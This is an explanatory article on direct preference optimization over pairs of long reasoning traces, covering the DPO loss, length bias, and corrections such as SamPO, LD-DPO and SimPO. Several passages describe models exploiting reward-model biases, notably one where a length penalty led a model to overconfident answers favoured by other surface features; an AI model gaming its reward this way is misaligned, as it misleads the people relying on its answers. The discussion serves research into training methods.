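# What preference training on pairs of long reasoning traces teaches about length and style

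## How a model is trained on pairs of reasoning traces

Preference training adjusts a language model using comparisons between responses. Developers collect two responses to a prompt, mark one as better, and change the model so that text like the better response becomes more probable and text like the worse one becomes less probable. For chat assistants, the aim was mostly to bring responses closer to what people like. Developers now also apply the method to reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, so each response in a pair can be thousands of words long. What a model learns from such long pairs is an open question. It may learn to reason better, or it may only learn to write more and to include phrases like "wait, let me check" more often.

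### From pretraining to a reasoning model

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to draw the next one. Every token takes the same amount of computation, as *Thinking LLMs* (2024) points out, so a model that must begin its answer at once can use no more computation on a hard question than on an easy one. Writing intermediate steps first lets the model use more computation before it answers. The text before the final answer is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Developers often hide it from users, but a monitor, meaning a person or program that uses the trace to predict or detect what the model does, can still read it.

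A newly pretrained model can continue all kinds of text but does not consistently reason before it answers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a full account of how one open model learned to do so in three stages.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate about 2.3 million complete responses, many of them written by other reasoning models. It does this by raising the probability of each token in a response given the tokens before it.

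Preference training follows, on 200,000 prompts with two responses each. The method is direct preference optimization (DPO).

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024). The model writes its own attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. For mathematics, the Olmo 3 checker returns 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. No such program exists for open-ended chat, so a judge model, a language model that scores or compares responses, returns a number between 0 and 1.

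SFT comes before reinforcement learning because reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the model already does now and then. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the subject, describes a model whose search queries were all malformed before SFT, so every attempt failed and the reward never changed. SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples was enough to make some attempts succeed.

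Many developers skip the middle stage. According to *What Broke & Why*, work on tasks with checkable answers often goes straight to reinforcement learning. Some developers still include it. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a model that was first trained on another model's outputs, then trained with DPO on roughly 18,000 pairs, with a correction for length.

### From comparisons to a loss

To learn from comparisons, a training method needs a rule that connects "this one is better" to numbers. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their games. Write $x$ for the prompt, $z$ for a whole response, and $R(x,z)$ for its reward, a hidden score for how good the response is. The probability that a labeller prefers $z_1$ to $z_2$ is then

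$$P(z_1 \succ z_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{R(x,z_1)}}{e^{R(x,z_1)}+e^{R(x,z_2)}}=\sigma\big(R(x,z_1)-R(x,z_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives about 0.73 and a lead of 3 about 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

Before DPO, developers fitted a separate network, the reward model, to a set of comparisons, and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high reward without letting it drift too far from where it began. In symbols, they looked for the model $\pi$ that maximises

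$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,z)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi(z\mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes $z$ in response to $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over responses the model writes. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the model after SFT. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's responses, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The positive constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from the reference model.

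Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. They start from a known solution to the problem above:

$$\pi^*(z\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x)\,e^{R(x,z)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{z}\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x)\,e^{R(x,z)/\beta}.$$

To see why this is the solution, substitute it back. The quantity to maximise becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is at its best, zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

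$$R(x,z)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(z\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference of two rewards, so it cancels. What remains is to put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, and to choose $\theta$ so that the observed preferences become as probable as possible. With $z_w$ for the chosen response, $z_l$ for the rejected one and $\mathcal{D}$ for the collection of pairs, the loss to minimise is

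$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z_w,z_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The implicit reward of a response, $\hat R_\theta(x,z)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x)}$, measures how much more likely the response has become since training began. When training starts, the model and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair contributes a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update then raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Both changes are scaled by the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(\hat R_\theta(x,z_l)-\hat R_\theta(x,z_w))$, which is large when the model ranks the pair incorrectly and shrinks once it ranks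 the pair correctly by a wide margin.

Because the loss depends only on the gap, it can fall while both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one drops faster. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports this on school-level word problems. Under plain DPO, the chosen solutions became less probable during training, and accuracy rose from 55.6% to 61.8%. With an added term that directly raises the probability of the chosen solution, one round of training on the same pairs brought accuracy to 73.1%.

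### One judgement for ten thousand tokens

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what precedes it. A logarithm turns the product into a sum, so for a response of $T$ tokens $z_1,\dots,z_T$ the implicit reward is

$$\hat R_\theta(x,z)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z_t\mid x,z_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_t\mid x,z_{<t})},$$

where $z_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Suppose a trace has 10,000 tokens, which is about the average that Ettinger and colleagues report for their model during reinforcement learning, and suppose training makes each token a mere 0.1% likelier. The whole trace is then some 22,000 times likelier than before. With $\beta=0.1$, the value Pang and colleagues used on the word problems, its implicit reward is 1. A long response can thus build up a sizeable total out of tiny shifts.

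The label records only which of the two responses was preferred, which is one bit of information for all of those 10,000 terms. It doesn't identify which step led to the preference, so within a single update the decisive deduction receives the same weight as the "hmm" before it.

The model can still learn which tokens matter. The original derivation of DPO treats a whole response as a single choice. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derive the same loss with each token as a separate decision, and argue that DPO can, to some degree, assign credit to individual tokens. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a study of models that write database queries, likewise cites evidence that training on whole sequences can concentrate reward on key tokens. The credit has to come from repetition across pairs. If a phrase appears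 equally often in chosen and rejected traces, it gets pushed up about as often as down, and the pushes roughly cancel. A phrase that appears mostly in chosen traces becomes more likely, whether it is part of checking units or just a "hmm".

### Trace and answer

For a reasoning model, the response $z$ has two parts: a trace $r$ and then an answer $y$. The model writes the trace first and the answer in the light of it, so

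$$\pi(r,y\mid x)=\pi(r\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,r),$$

and the implicit reward splits into a part for the trace and a part for the answer. If the trace has 10,000 tokens and the answer 200, about 98% of the terms in the sum belong to the trace.

People who label pairs usually care about the answer. In *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive that the loss should then compare the total probability of each answer, summed over every trace that could lead to it, $\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_r \pi(r,y\mid x)$. Training on this total would spread the credit over all those traces, so the accidental wording of any one of them would count for little. The sum has far too many terms to compute, so in practice developers use only the one trace the model happened to write for each answer. The loss then compares the preferred trace and answer $(r_w,y_w)$ with the rejected ones $(r_l,y_l)$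 as whole texts, and the accidental wording of both traces affects the update.

Zhu and colleagues treat the accidents as noise. They mix the whole-trace loss with a second DPO loss on answers the model gives without a reasoning trace. This second loss is steadier but ignores the reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with the mixture won 24.2% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, compared with 19.1% when trained with ordinary DPO. Trace noise therefore seems to hurt performance, at least for chat.

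The text a judge reads can also differ from the text the loss trains. In *Thinking LLMs*, the judge model read only the answers, partly because no judge existed that could assess private thoughts, and partly because better answers were the goal. DPO ran on thought and answer together, so training changed the thoughts even though nothing had assessed them. Before this training, asking the model to write thoughts first cut its win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 24.9% to 17.3%. After several rounds, the thinking version reached 52.5%, against 48.4% for a version trained the same way to answer directly. These figures measure only the answers, so they don't show whether a reader would find the thoughts any sounder.

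### Where the pairs come from

Developers make pairs in four main ways, and in each of them the two sides differ in more than quality.

Pang and colleagues had a model write 30 solutions to each problem, then drew ten pairs per problem, each with a correct solution as the chosen trace and an incorrect one as the rejected trace. They judged correctness only by the final answer and did not check the steps. A rejected trace may therefore be sound except for one mistake near the end, and a chosen trace may have reached the right answer by luck. The two traces can also differ in length, since a model that is stuck may try one approach after another. They could differ in authorship too, because Pang and colleagues added the human-written solution to the correct set so that every problem had at least one, while the model wrote all the incorrect solutions.

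One way to build pairs is to have a more capable model write the chosen response and a less capable one write the rejected response, so that nobody needs to check either. Ettinger and colleagues paired Qwen3 32B with Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of its size. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tried a much narrower gap, with models of 7 and 3 billion parameters. The chosen and rejected responses then differ in every way the two models' writing differs, including vocabulary, layout, typical length and the tendency to repeat. Filtering can add to these differences. Ettinger and colleagues screened only the chosen responses for unwanted topics and for mentions of other models' identities.

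*More is Less* (2025) studied pairs in which the chosen response came from a stronger model and the rejected one from the model being trained. A linear classifier could easily tell the two apart, and the trained model seemed to learn the difference in style more than the intended lesson. The finding may not carry over to pairs of long reasoning traces, because the intended lesson was safe behaviour and the responses were not long traces.

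**Long against short.** Developers who want to reduce computation can mark the shorter of two good responses as chosen. In *Learning When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO* (2026), a model attempts each database question 16 times without a trace. If all 16 attempts succeed, a response without a trace becomes the chosen one. Developers can just as easily favour the longer response. These pairs are meant to differ in length, but they also differ in what the extra text did, which may have been idle repetition or a check that would have caught an error. *ChainPrune* (2026) analyses a decline in reasoning performance when DPO favours the shorter response. The shorter response can also contain padding, such as "Hmm, okay, let me think" in one of that paper's chosen traces.

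**Judge-ranked pairs.** A judge model can rank responses when no answer key exists, or when every response is right. For *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), models from several families wrote four traces each for 64,000 prompts. The researchers discarded every trace with a wrong answer before comparing any, so correctness could not decide the label. The judge's other biases remain, and the best known is length bias, a preference for longer responses. Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, models it by treating a judge's score as the response's length multiplied by its underlying merit, a simplification offered only for intuition. *Thinking LLMs* warns that such a bias makes responses grow with every round of training. Its remedy is to put scores and lengths on a common scale and subtract a fraction of the length from the score before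 picking the best and worst responses.

### A worked example

Take a small problem: reduce the fraction 16/64 to its lowest terms. Here are two invented traces, far shorter than real ones.

> **Trace A.** Both numbers divide by 16. Sixteen goes into 16 once and into 64 four times. So the fraction equals 1/4.

> **Trace B.** Hmm, this fraction might reduce. There is a 6 in the top and a 6 in the bottom, so perhaps the sixes cancel, which leaves 1 over 4. Wait, let me double-check. A quarter seems about the right size for this. So it is probably 1/4.

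Both traces end in the right answer, but Trace B is more than twice as long, at 46 words to 20. It contains hedging, using "might", "perhaps" and "probably" about a calculation with a definite answer. It also contains the reflection markers "Hmm" and "Wait", which often introduce a second look at an earlier step. The second look achieves little here because it only checks whether the answer is roughly the right size, and many wrong answers would pass too. Multiplying 64 by 1/4 to get back to 16 would have been a real check.

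Trace B's serious fault is cancelling a digit that appears in both the numerator and the denominator. This is not a valid operation, and it gives the right result for 16/64 only by coincidence. Applied to 12/24, it gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. Trace A is sound because each step follows from the one before and its method works on any fraction.

These properties can occur in other combinations. The trace "Cancel the sixes: 1/4" is shorter than either trace and no better than B. A longer trace might read "Wait, digits do not cancel like that, but 16 times 4 is 64, so it is 1/4 after all", where the marker introduces a needed correction.

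A checker that scores only the final answers would give A and B the same score, so it would never pair them. But it could pair Trace B, as the chosen response, with a third attempt whose answer was wrong. Training on that pair would make the illegal cancellation more probable, along with the hedges and the "Wait". A developer who prefers short responses would choose A over B, and so would a careful judge, but a judge biased toward longer responses might well choose B.

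Suppose A wins. It is shorter, more confident and free of markers, and it alone has valid reasoning. The label does not record which of these differences led to the choice, and one pair is not enough to tell. What the model learns depends on which differences recur across many thousands of pairs and how readily training picks up each one. Researchers have defended three views of the outcome.

One view is that the pairs mainly teach surface features, above all length and stock phrases, because these are the easiest way to tell the two traces apart. A second view is that longer and more reflective traces should be preferred, because the extra text lets a model explore alternatives and catch its own mistakes. A third view is that the contrast between a better and a worse trace improves the reasoning itself, even when neither trace is especially good.

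## The view that comparing whole responses teaches length

If preference pairs mainly teach surface features, a model should learn length first, because it can tell which of two texts is longer without understanding their arguments. Much of the apparent gain in quality would then come from judges preferring longer answers.

Most of the evidence comes from chat models from 2023 and 2024, whose answers were a few hundred tokens long. Those models are outdated, but developers now apply the same DPO loss to reasoning traces.

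### Longer answers after preference training

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied the older method, reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. It trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open questions. Stack ranked answers on technical forums by upvotes. In RLCD, a model wrote a good and a bad reply by following different instructions. Answers grew longer on all three sets: from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

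To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length into 20-token buckets and compared rewards before and after training within each bucket. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within buckets, so about 2% of the gain came from something other than length. That share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers after training were as short as those before. In a second run, with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the share was 15%.

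They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scores an answer only by how close it comes to a target length. The formula did about as well as the reward model fitted to preferences. On WebGPT, simulated annotators preferred the resulting answers to those of the SFT model 56% of the time, against 58% for the learned reward. On RLCD, the figures were 64% for the formula and 63% for the learned reward.

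But extra length alone does not explain this result. The length-only reward produced WebGPT answers averaging 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight answers from the SFT model gave longer answers, of 141 tokens, but they won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, which would take the model far from its starting point, so the easiest way to write more was to add description. Without the penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%. Pressure towards length can therefore improve a text if something else rules out padding.

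In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same thing happens under DPO. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue data and on summaries of Reddit posts. The DPO models' answers were, on average, about twice as long as those in the training data. In one dialogue run, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and the win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, did not improve after that.

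### Biased data

The simplest explanation is that the chosen responses in the data tend to be longer. In the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, a rule that always picks the longer response agrees with the label 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time. This tendency is modest, but the scores from reward models trained on the data correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. Most pairs were too hard for the reward models, which scored the two responses almost equally throughout training. When a reward model did score them far apart, it mostly favoured the longer response, even if the shorter one was labelled as better.

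Singhal and colleagues then balanced the data, discarding pairs until the chosen response was shorter as often as it was longer, and by similar amounts. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The model trained with the new reward wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before training, and beat the standard version in 57% of comparisons, so the reward model had evidently learned something other than length from those pairs. On WebGPT, balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing, so it had learned little apart from length. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, which suggests that an imbalance in the counts is only part of the problem.

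In the data that Park and colleagues used, chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones. They averaged 79.6 tokens versus 75.7 in the dialogue set, and 37.9 versus 35.2 in the summarization set. A difference of 5 to 8% does not obviously lead to answers twice as long. Park and colleagues attribute the growth to extrapolation. The implicit reward had little or no relation to length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variance on answers that the trained models wrote.

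Some of that correlation would appear whatever the model had learned. A trained model tends to write the tokens that training made more likely, so each token adds, on average, zero or more to the log-ratio against the reference model, and a longer answer has more tokens to add. *LaSeR* (2025) shows the same pattern in 32 reasoning traces for one competition mathematics problem. The log-ratio against a base model grew with the number of tokens, and longer traces tended to finish with higher totals. So the doubling in length is better evidence for the view than the correlation is.

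### The loss as a second cause

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that the DPO loss depends on length even when the labels are fair, because the implicit reward of a longer response has more terms.

Suppose the chosen trace has 8,000 tokens and the rejected one 2,000, with $\beta=0.1$. Suppose also that training has made every token in both traces 0.001 nats likelier than under the reference model. A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, and 0.001 nats means about 0.1% likelier. The implicit rewards are

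$$\hat R_\theta(x,z_w)=0.1\times 8000\times 0.001=0.8,\qquad \hat R_\theta(x,z_l)=0.1\times 2000\times 0.001=0.2.$$

The margin between the two traces, $\Delta$, is 0.6, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.6)\approx 0.437$, down from 0.693 at the start of training. The model has learned nothing about reasoning, because every token in both traces received the same small adjustment.

Swapping the labels makes the 2,000-token trace the chosen one, so the margin becomes −0.6 and the loss rises to about 1.037. Training could bring the loss back down to 0.437 by making every token 0.001 nats less likely, which would give rewards of −0.2 for the chosen trace and −0.8 for the rejected one. On pairs like this, training can reduce the loss by lowering the probability of good and bad text alike.

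If a dataset contains equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the uniform upward push gives an average loss of 0.737, which is higher than with no push. If the longer trace is the chosen one in 60% of pairs, the average is 0.677, which is lower than with no push. In this example, the summed loss favours long responses only when the data does. It turns the imbalance in the data into a push on every token, and the size of the push depends on the difference in length.

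Raising the probability of each token in the chosen trace can also make the model write more. At every position before the end of the trace, this takes probability away from the alternatives, including the token that ends the text. An 8,000-token trace has almost 8,000 such positions. If the rejected trace ends at 2,000 tokens, training also makes the model less likely to end it there.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses and compare the sizes of the results:

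$$\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial \pi_\theta(z_w\mid x)}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial \pi_\theta(z_l\mid x)}\right|=\frac{\pi_\theta(z_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(z_w\mid x)}.$$

Longer texts usually have much smaller probabilities, and therefore larger derivatives. Liu and colleagues argue that this leads to verbosity through two combined effects. When the chosen response is longer, training focuses on making it more likely. When the rejected response is longer, training focuses on making it less likely, which does not make the shorter chosen response any more likely.

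This argument has a gap because training adjusts the model's parameters, and changing them moves a tiny probability by a correspondingly tiny amount, which cancels the large derivative. The two derivatives with respect to the log-probabilities have the same size, $\beta\sigma(-\Delta)$, so the asymmetry that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states between the log-probabilities themselves is incorrect for the DPO loss. Lu and colleagues' point still holds, because a longer response contributes more terms to the update.

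In measurements from real training, *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) finds that the loss on 1,000 pairs is higher when the chosen response is longer, the reverse of the first case in the worked example. One possible reason is that tokens often become less likely during DPO, as those in the chosen solutions did in Pang and colleagues' run. If every token falls by 0.001 nats, the 8,000-token chosen trace gets a reward of −0.8 and the 2,000-token rejected trace gets −0.2, which gives a loss of 1.037. A higher loss also gives a pair more weight in the next update, so the pairs with long chosen responses then influence training most.

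The best test of the loss comes from Lu and colleagues. They drew two sets of 27,000 pairs from one preference dataset, one in which the chosen response was longer and one in which it was shorter, and trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on each. Before this training, the model averaged 49.7 on five benchmarks. Training on the longer-chosen pairs raised the average to 51.0, while training on the shorter-chosen pairs lowered it to 40.6 and reduced the model's score for following checkable instructions from 37.2 to 6.0. The two sets contain different pairs, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the loss caused the difference. But when Lu and colleagues trained on the same shorter-chosen pairs with a loss that removes the difference in token counts, the average was 49.7, the same as before training, so most of the drop came from how the original loss handled length.

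### Four ways to correct the loss

All four corrections below change the quantity inside $\sigma$. Here $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, and $\rho_t$ is the log of the ratio of token $t$'s probability under the model to its probability under the reference model. Plain DPO gives each response a reward of $\beta\sum_t\rho_t$.

Park and colleagues put a price on length. They subtract $\alpha$ for every token from the reward that the model is supposed to maximise, and repeat the DPO derivation with $R-\alpha T$ in place of $R$. The loss for a pair becomes

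$$-\log\sigma\big(\Delta+\alpha(T_w-T_l)\big).$$

The method adds $\alpha$ to the chosen response's margin for each token by which it is longer than the rejected one, and subtracts $\alpha$ for each token by which it is shorter. Pairs with a longer chosen response therefore have less influence on training, and pairs with a shorter one have more. On dialogue, models trained this way matched the length of more tightly constrained DPO models and had win rates close to 20% higher. However, the method applies the same adjustment to every extra token, whatever the question and whatever the token contributes. Park and colleagues used $\alpha=0.01$ in some of their dialogue runs. With the 8,000- and 2,000-token traces, that value adds 60 to the margin, and the weight of the pair falls to roughly $e^{-60}$. The pair would have almost no effect on training, while the reversed pair would get nearly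 full weight, so long traces would need a far smaller $\alpha$.

SamPO, the method of Lu and colleagues, compares equal numbers of tokens. It takes the length of the shorter response, $m=\min(T_w,T_l)$, draws $m$ tokens at random from each response, and adds up $\rho_t$ over those tokens only. In the worked example, both traces then score 0.2, so the margin is zero and a uniform push leaves the loss at 0.693. This assumes that a random sample of tokens can stand in for the whole response. When a trace of 8,000 tokens is compared with one of 2,000, each token in the longer trace has a one-in-four chance of being sampled, including the token where the argument changes direction. Lu and colleagues still saw gains on reasoning. In a human evaluation of a 72-billion-parameter model, annotators accepted 83.6% of its answers to logic and mathematics questions after SamPO and 73.3% after DPO.

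LD-DPO, from Liu and colleagues, keeps all the tokens but gives less weight to those beyond the shorter response's length:

$$\hat R(x,z)=\beta\Big(\sum_{t\le m}\rho_t+\alpha\sum_{t>m}\rho_t\Big),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a discount, unrelated to the per-token penalty in the previous method. The formula also applies it to the reference model. With $\alpha=1$ this is plain DPO, and with $\alpha=0$ the surplus is ignored. With $\alpha=0.5$, the worked example has a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.554. The best settings for three chat models were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. Since $\alpha=0$ was never best, the surplus must have contained something useful. Answers were 7.8 to 37.9% shorter than with DPO.

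LD-DPO assumes that the surplus text in a longer response comes at the end. That is reasonable for a chat answer that rambles on after making its point, but a reasoning model reaches its conclusion at the end of the trace and then gives its final answer, so the discount would fall on those tokens in the longer response. One result also fits poorly with Liu and colleagues' theory that long chosen responses are the main cause of verbosity. Discounting only the chosen responses shortened one model's answers by 41 tokens, and discounting only the rejected responses shortened them by 42.

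Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, remove the reference model and use the average log-probability per token:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{T_w}\log\pi_\theta(z_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{T_l}\log\pi_\theta(z_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big).$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen response should outscore the rejected one. Raising every token's log-probability by 0.001 nats raises both responses' averages equally, so the difference between them stays the same. When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length from the loss, one model's length-adjusted win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%, and the model began to produce long, repetitive text.

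The same experiments indicate that DPO's reference model offsets some of the length effect. On held-out responses, the correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 with neither a reference model nor division by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. This correlation does not measure verbosity, though, since the DPO models wrote answers no longer than SimPO's.

SimPO averages over all the tokens in a response, on the assumption that this average reflects quality. In an 8,000-token trace, a decisive step one token long makes up only 1/8,000 of the average. SimPO also has no reference model, so there is less to keep the model from drifting during training. When Lu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model with SimPO, its accuracy on school-level word problems fell from 40.6% to 29.6%. On dialogue, another model's replies shrank to an average of 15 tokens, and some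 were just "Sure!".

Developers can also divide the reward by length and keep the reference model. *Limite 1B* does this with $\beta=5$, on the grounds that the summed reward partly reflects length rather than quality. However, *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), which uses a variant of DPO that weights tokens by attention, reports that dividing by length made scores on two chat benchmarks significantly worse. It attributes this to the model maximising the average reward per token at the expense of the total.

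### Do the corrections work?

Three of these studies tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model on AlpacaEval 2 and measured its win rate, adjusted for length. The best method differed between studies.

| Training | Meng and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 26.0 | 22.9 | 38.3 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 23.2 | 40.2 |
| Length term of Park and colleagues | 41.1 | 27.4 | 41.1 |
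| SimPO | 44.7 | 31.3 | 39.1 |
| SamPO | not tested | 32.0 | 40.8 |
| LD-DPO | not tested | not tested | 44.0 |

In each column, the method that the study introduced scores highest. The columns use different training pairs and different versions of the judge, so the numbers are comparable only within a column. SimPO is 4.4 points ahead of DPO in one study and 1.1 points behind it in another. Adding the length term consistently improves on plain DPO, by 0.8 to 4.2 points. This supports the claim that plain DPO uses some of its training signal on length, but it doesn't show which correction is right.

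Shorter answers are not proof of success either. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter chat model by reinforcement learning with a length penalty. Its answers became shorter but overconfident, and accuracy fell on open factual questions while holding steady on multiple-choice ones. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. Their explanation is that the reward model still favoured other surface features, and training reinforced those once longer answers no longer raised the reward. They surveyed 30 published corrections for such biases and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out a similar shift. This is a reason to measure hedging and reflection markers whenever a method shortens reasoning traces.

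### Comparing answers of equal length

If preference training taught only length, its benefits should disappear when judges compare answers of similar length. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, using the Tülu 2 models before and after DPO. AlpacaEval compares every model's answers with the same set of GPT-4 answers. Hu and colleagues instead had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length ranges, from under 200 words to 800–1,000 words, and compared each model answer with a reference from the same range.

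| Model size | Rise in average length | Gain on AlpacaEval | Gain at matched length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 204 to 283 | 4.73 points | 3.20 points |
| 13 billion | 193 to 277 | 6.47 points | 5.10 points |
| 70 billion | 184 to 267 | 8.33 points | 6.96 points |

DPO made answers more than a third longer, which inflated its scores on standard benchmarks, but between two-thirds and five-sixths of the gain remains after accounting for length. This is the strongest reply to the view from the chat era. The largest model keeps the largest share of its gain, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

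The reply is limited because buckets 200 words wide still allow differences in length within each bucket, and because the judge, GPT-4, may favour other surface features that DPO also teaches, such as layout or tone. However, Hu and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with people's on three styles of answer, and at matched length the win rates from GPT-4 and from people differed by only about one percentage point.

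Their other experiments suggest why length and quality are so hard to separate. When they pasted a GPT-4 answer three times in a row, it won less often than the original, so the judge did not reward length alone. More detailed answers won more often than concise ones. Length seems to help mainly because longer answers usually contain more information. A model that learns to write more may therefore also learn to include more information, so the view is too strong if it treats every added word as waste.

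### From chat answers to reasoning traces

The summed loss works the same way on reasoning traces, but the differences in length are much larger. In the dialogue data, chosen and rejected replies differed by 3.9 tokens on average. With $\beta=0.1$, a shift of 0.001 nats per token turns that difference into a margin of 0.0004. For traces that differ by 6,000 tokens, the margin is 0.6. A shift too small to matter in chat can therefore account for much of the early fall in the loss on long traces, so a falling loss is poor evidence that the model has learned to reason.

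The length bias in chat data may not run in the same direction in reasoning traces. Chat labels mostly come from people or judge models who prefer longer answers. Many trace pairs are instead labelled by a checker, and *LaSeR* reports that wrong solutions to reasoning problems are generally longer than right ones. Most pairs in such a dataset would then have the shorter trace chosen, as in the reversed example. On the length view, a model trained on them should learn to write less or suffer the kind of damage that Lu and colleagues saw with their shorter-chosen pairs. In pairs from a strong and a weak model, like those of Ettinger and colleagues, the chosen trace could be the longer or the shorter one, so anyone testing the view has to count the tokens on each side first.

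Settings for chat also need rethinking for long reasoning traces. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains an OLMo 2 model with length-normalised DPO and keeps only pairs in which both sequences are shorter than 2,048 tokens. This is a sensible way to save resources for chat, but it would remove every trace in the worked example's longer class. Truncating long sequences on the right, the usual alternative, would remove the final answer and keep the reasoning that led to it.

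Correcting for length by dividing by the number of tokens can weaken the penalty for long wrong traces, because each token counts for less as the trace grows. With $\beta=5$, each token in a 50-token reply has a factor of 0.1 in the reward, the same as in summed DPO with $\beta=0.1$. In an 8,000-token trace the factor is about 0.0006. If one wrong trace is four times as long as another, training pushes each token in the longer trace down a quarter as hard. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models has had a similar problem. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes how a common algorithm, GRPO, diluted the penalty for long incorrect traces by normalising over their tokens, and how a variant called Dr. GRPO corrected this.

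The biggest difference is that harder mathematics problems need more steps, whereas two chat replies of different lengths could often be equally good. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy first rises and then falls as traces grow. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) found that models with longer traces also repeated themselves more, and that some of the longest traces were stuck in loops. One model in the same comparison wrote short traces with little repetition on easy tests and used more tokens on advanced mathematics. Length is a bad sign when it stays high regardless of difficulty, but a correction based only on token counts cannot distinguish this from the extra length a hard problem needs.

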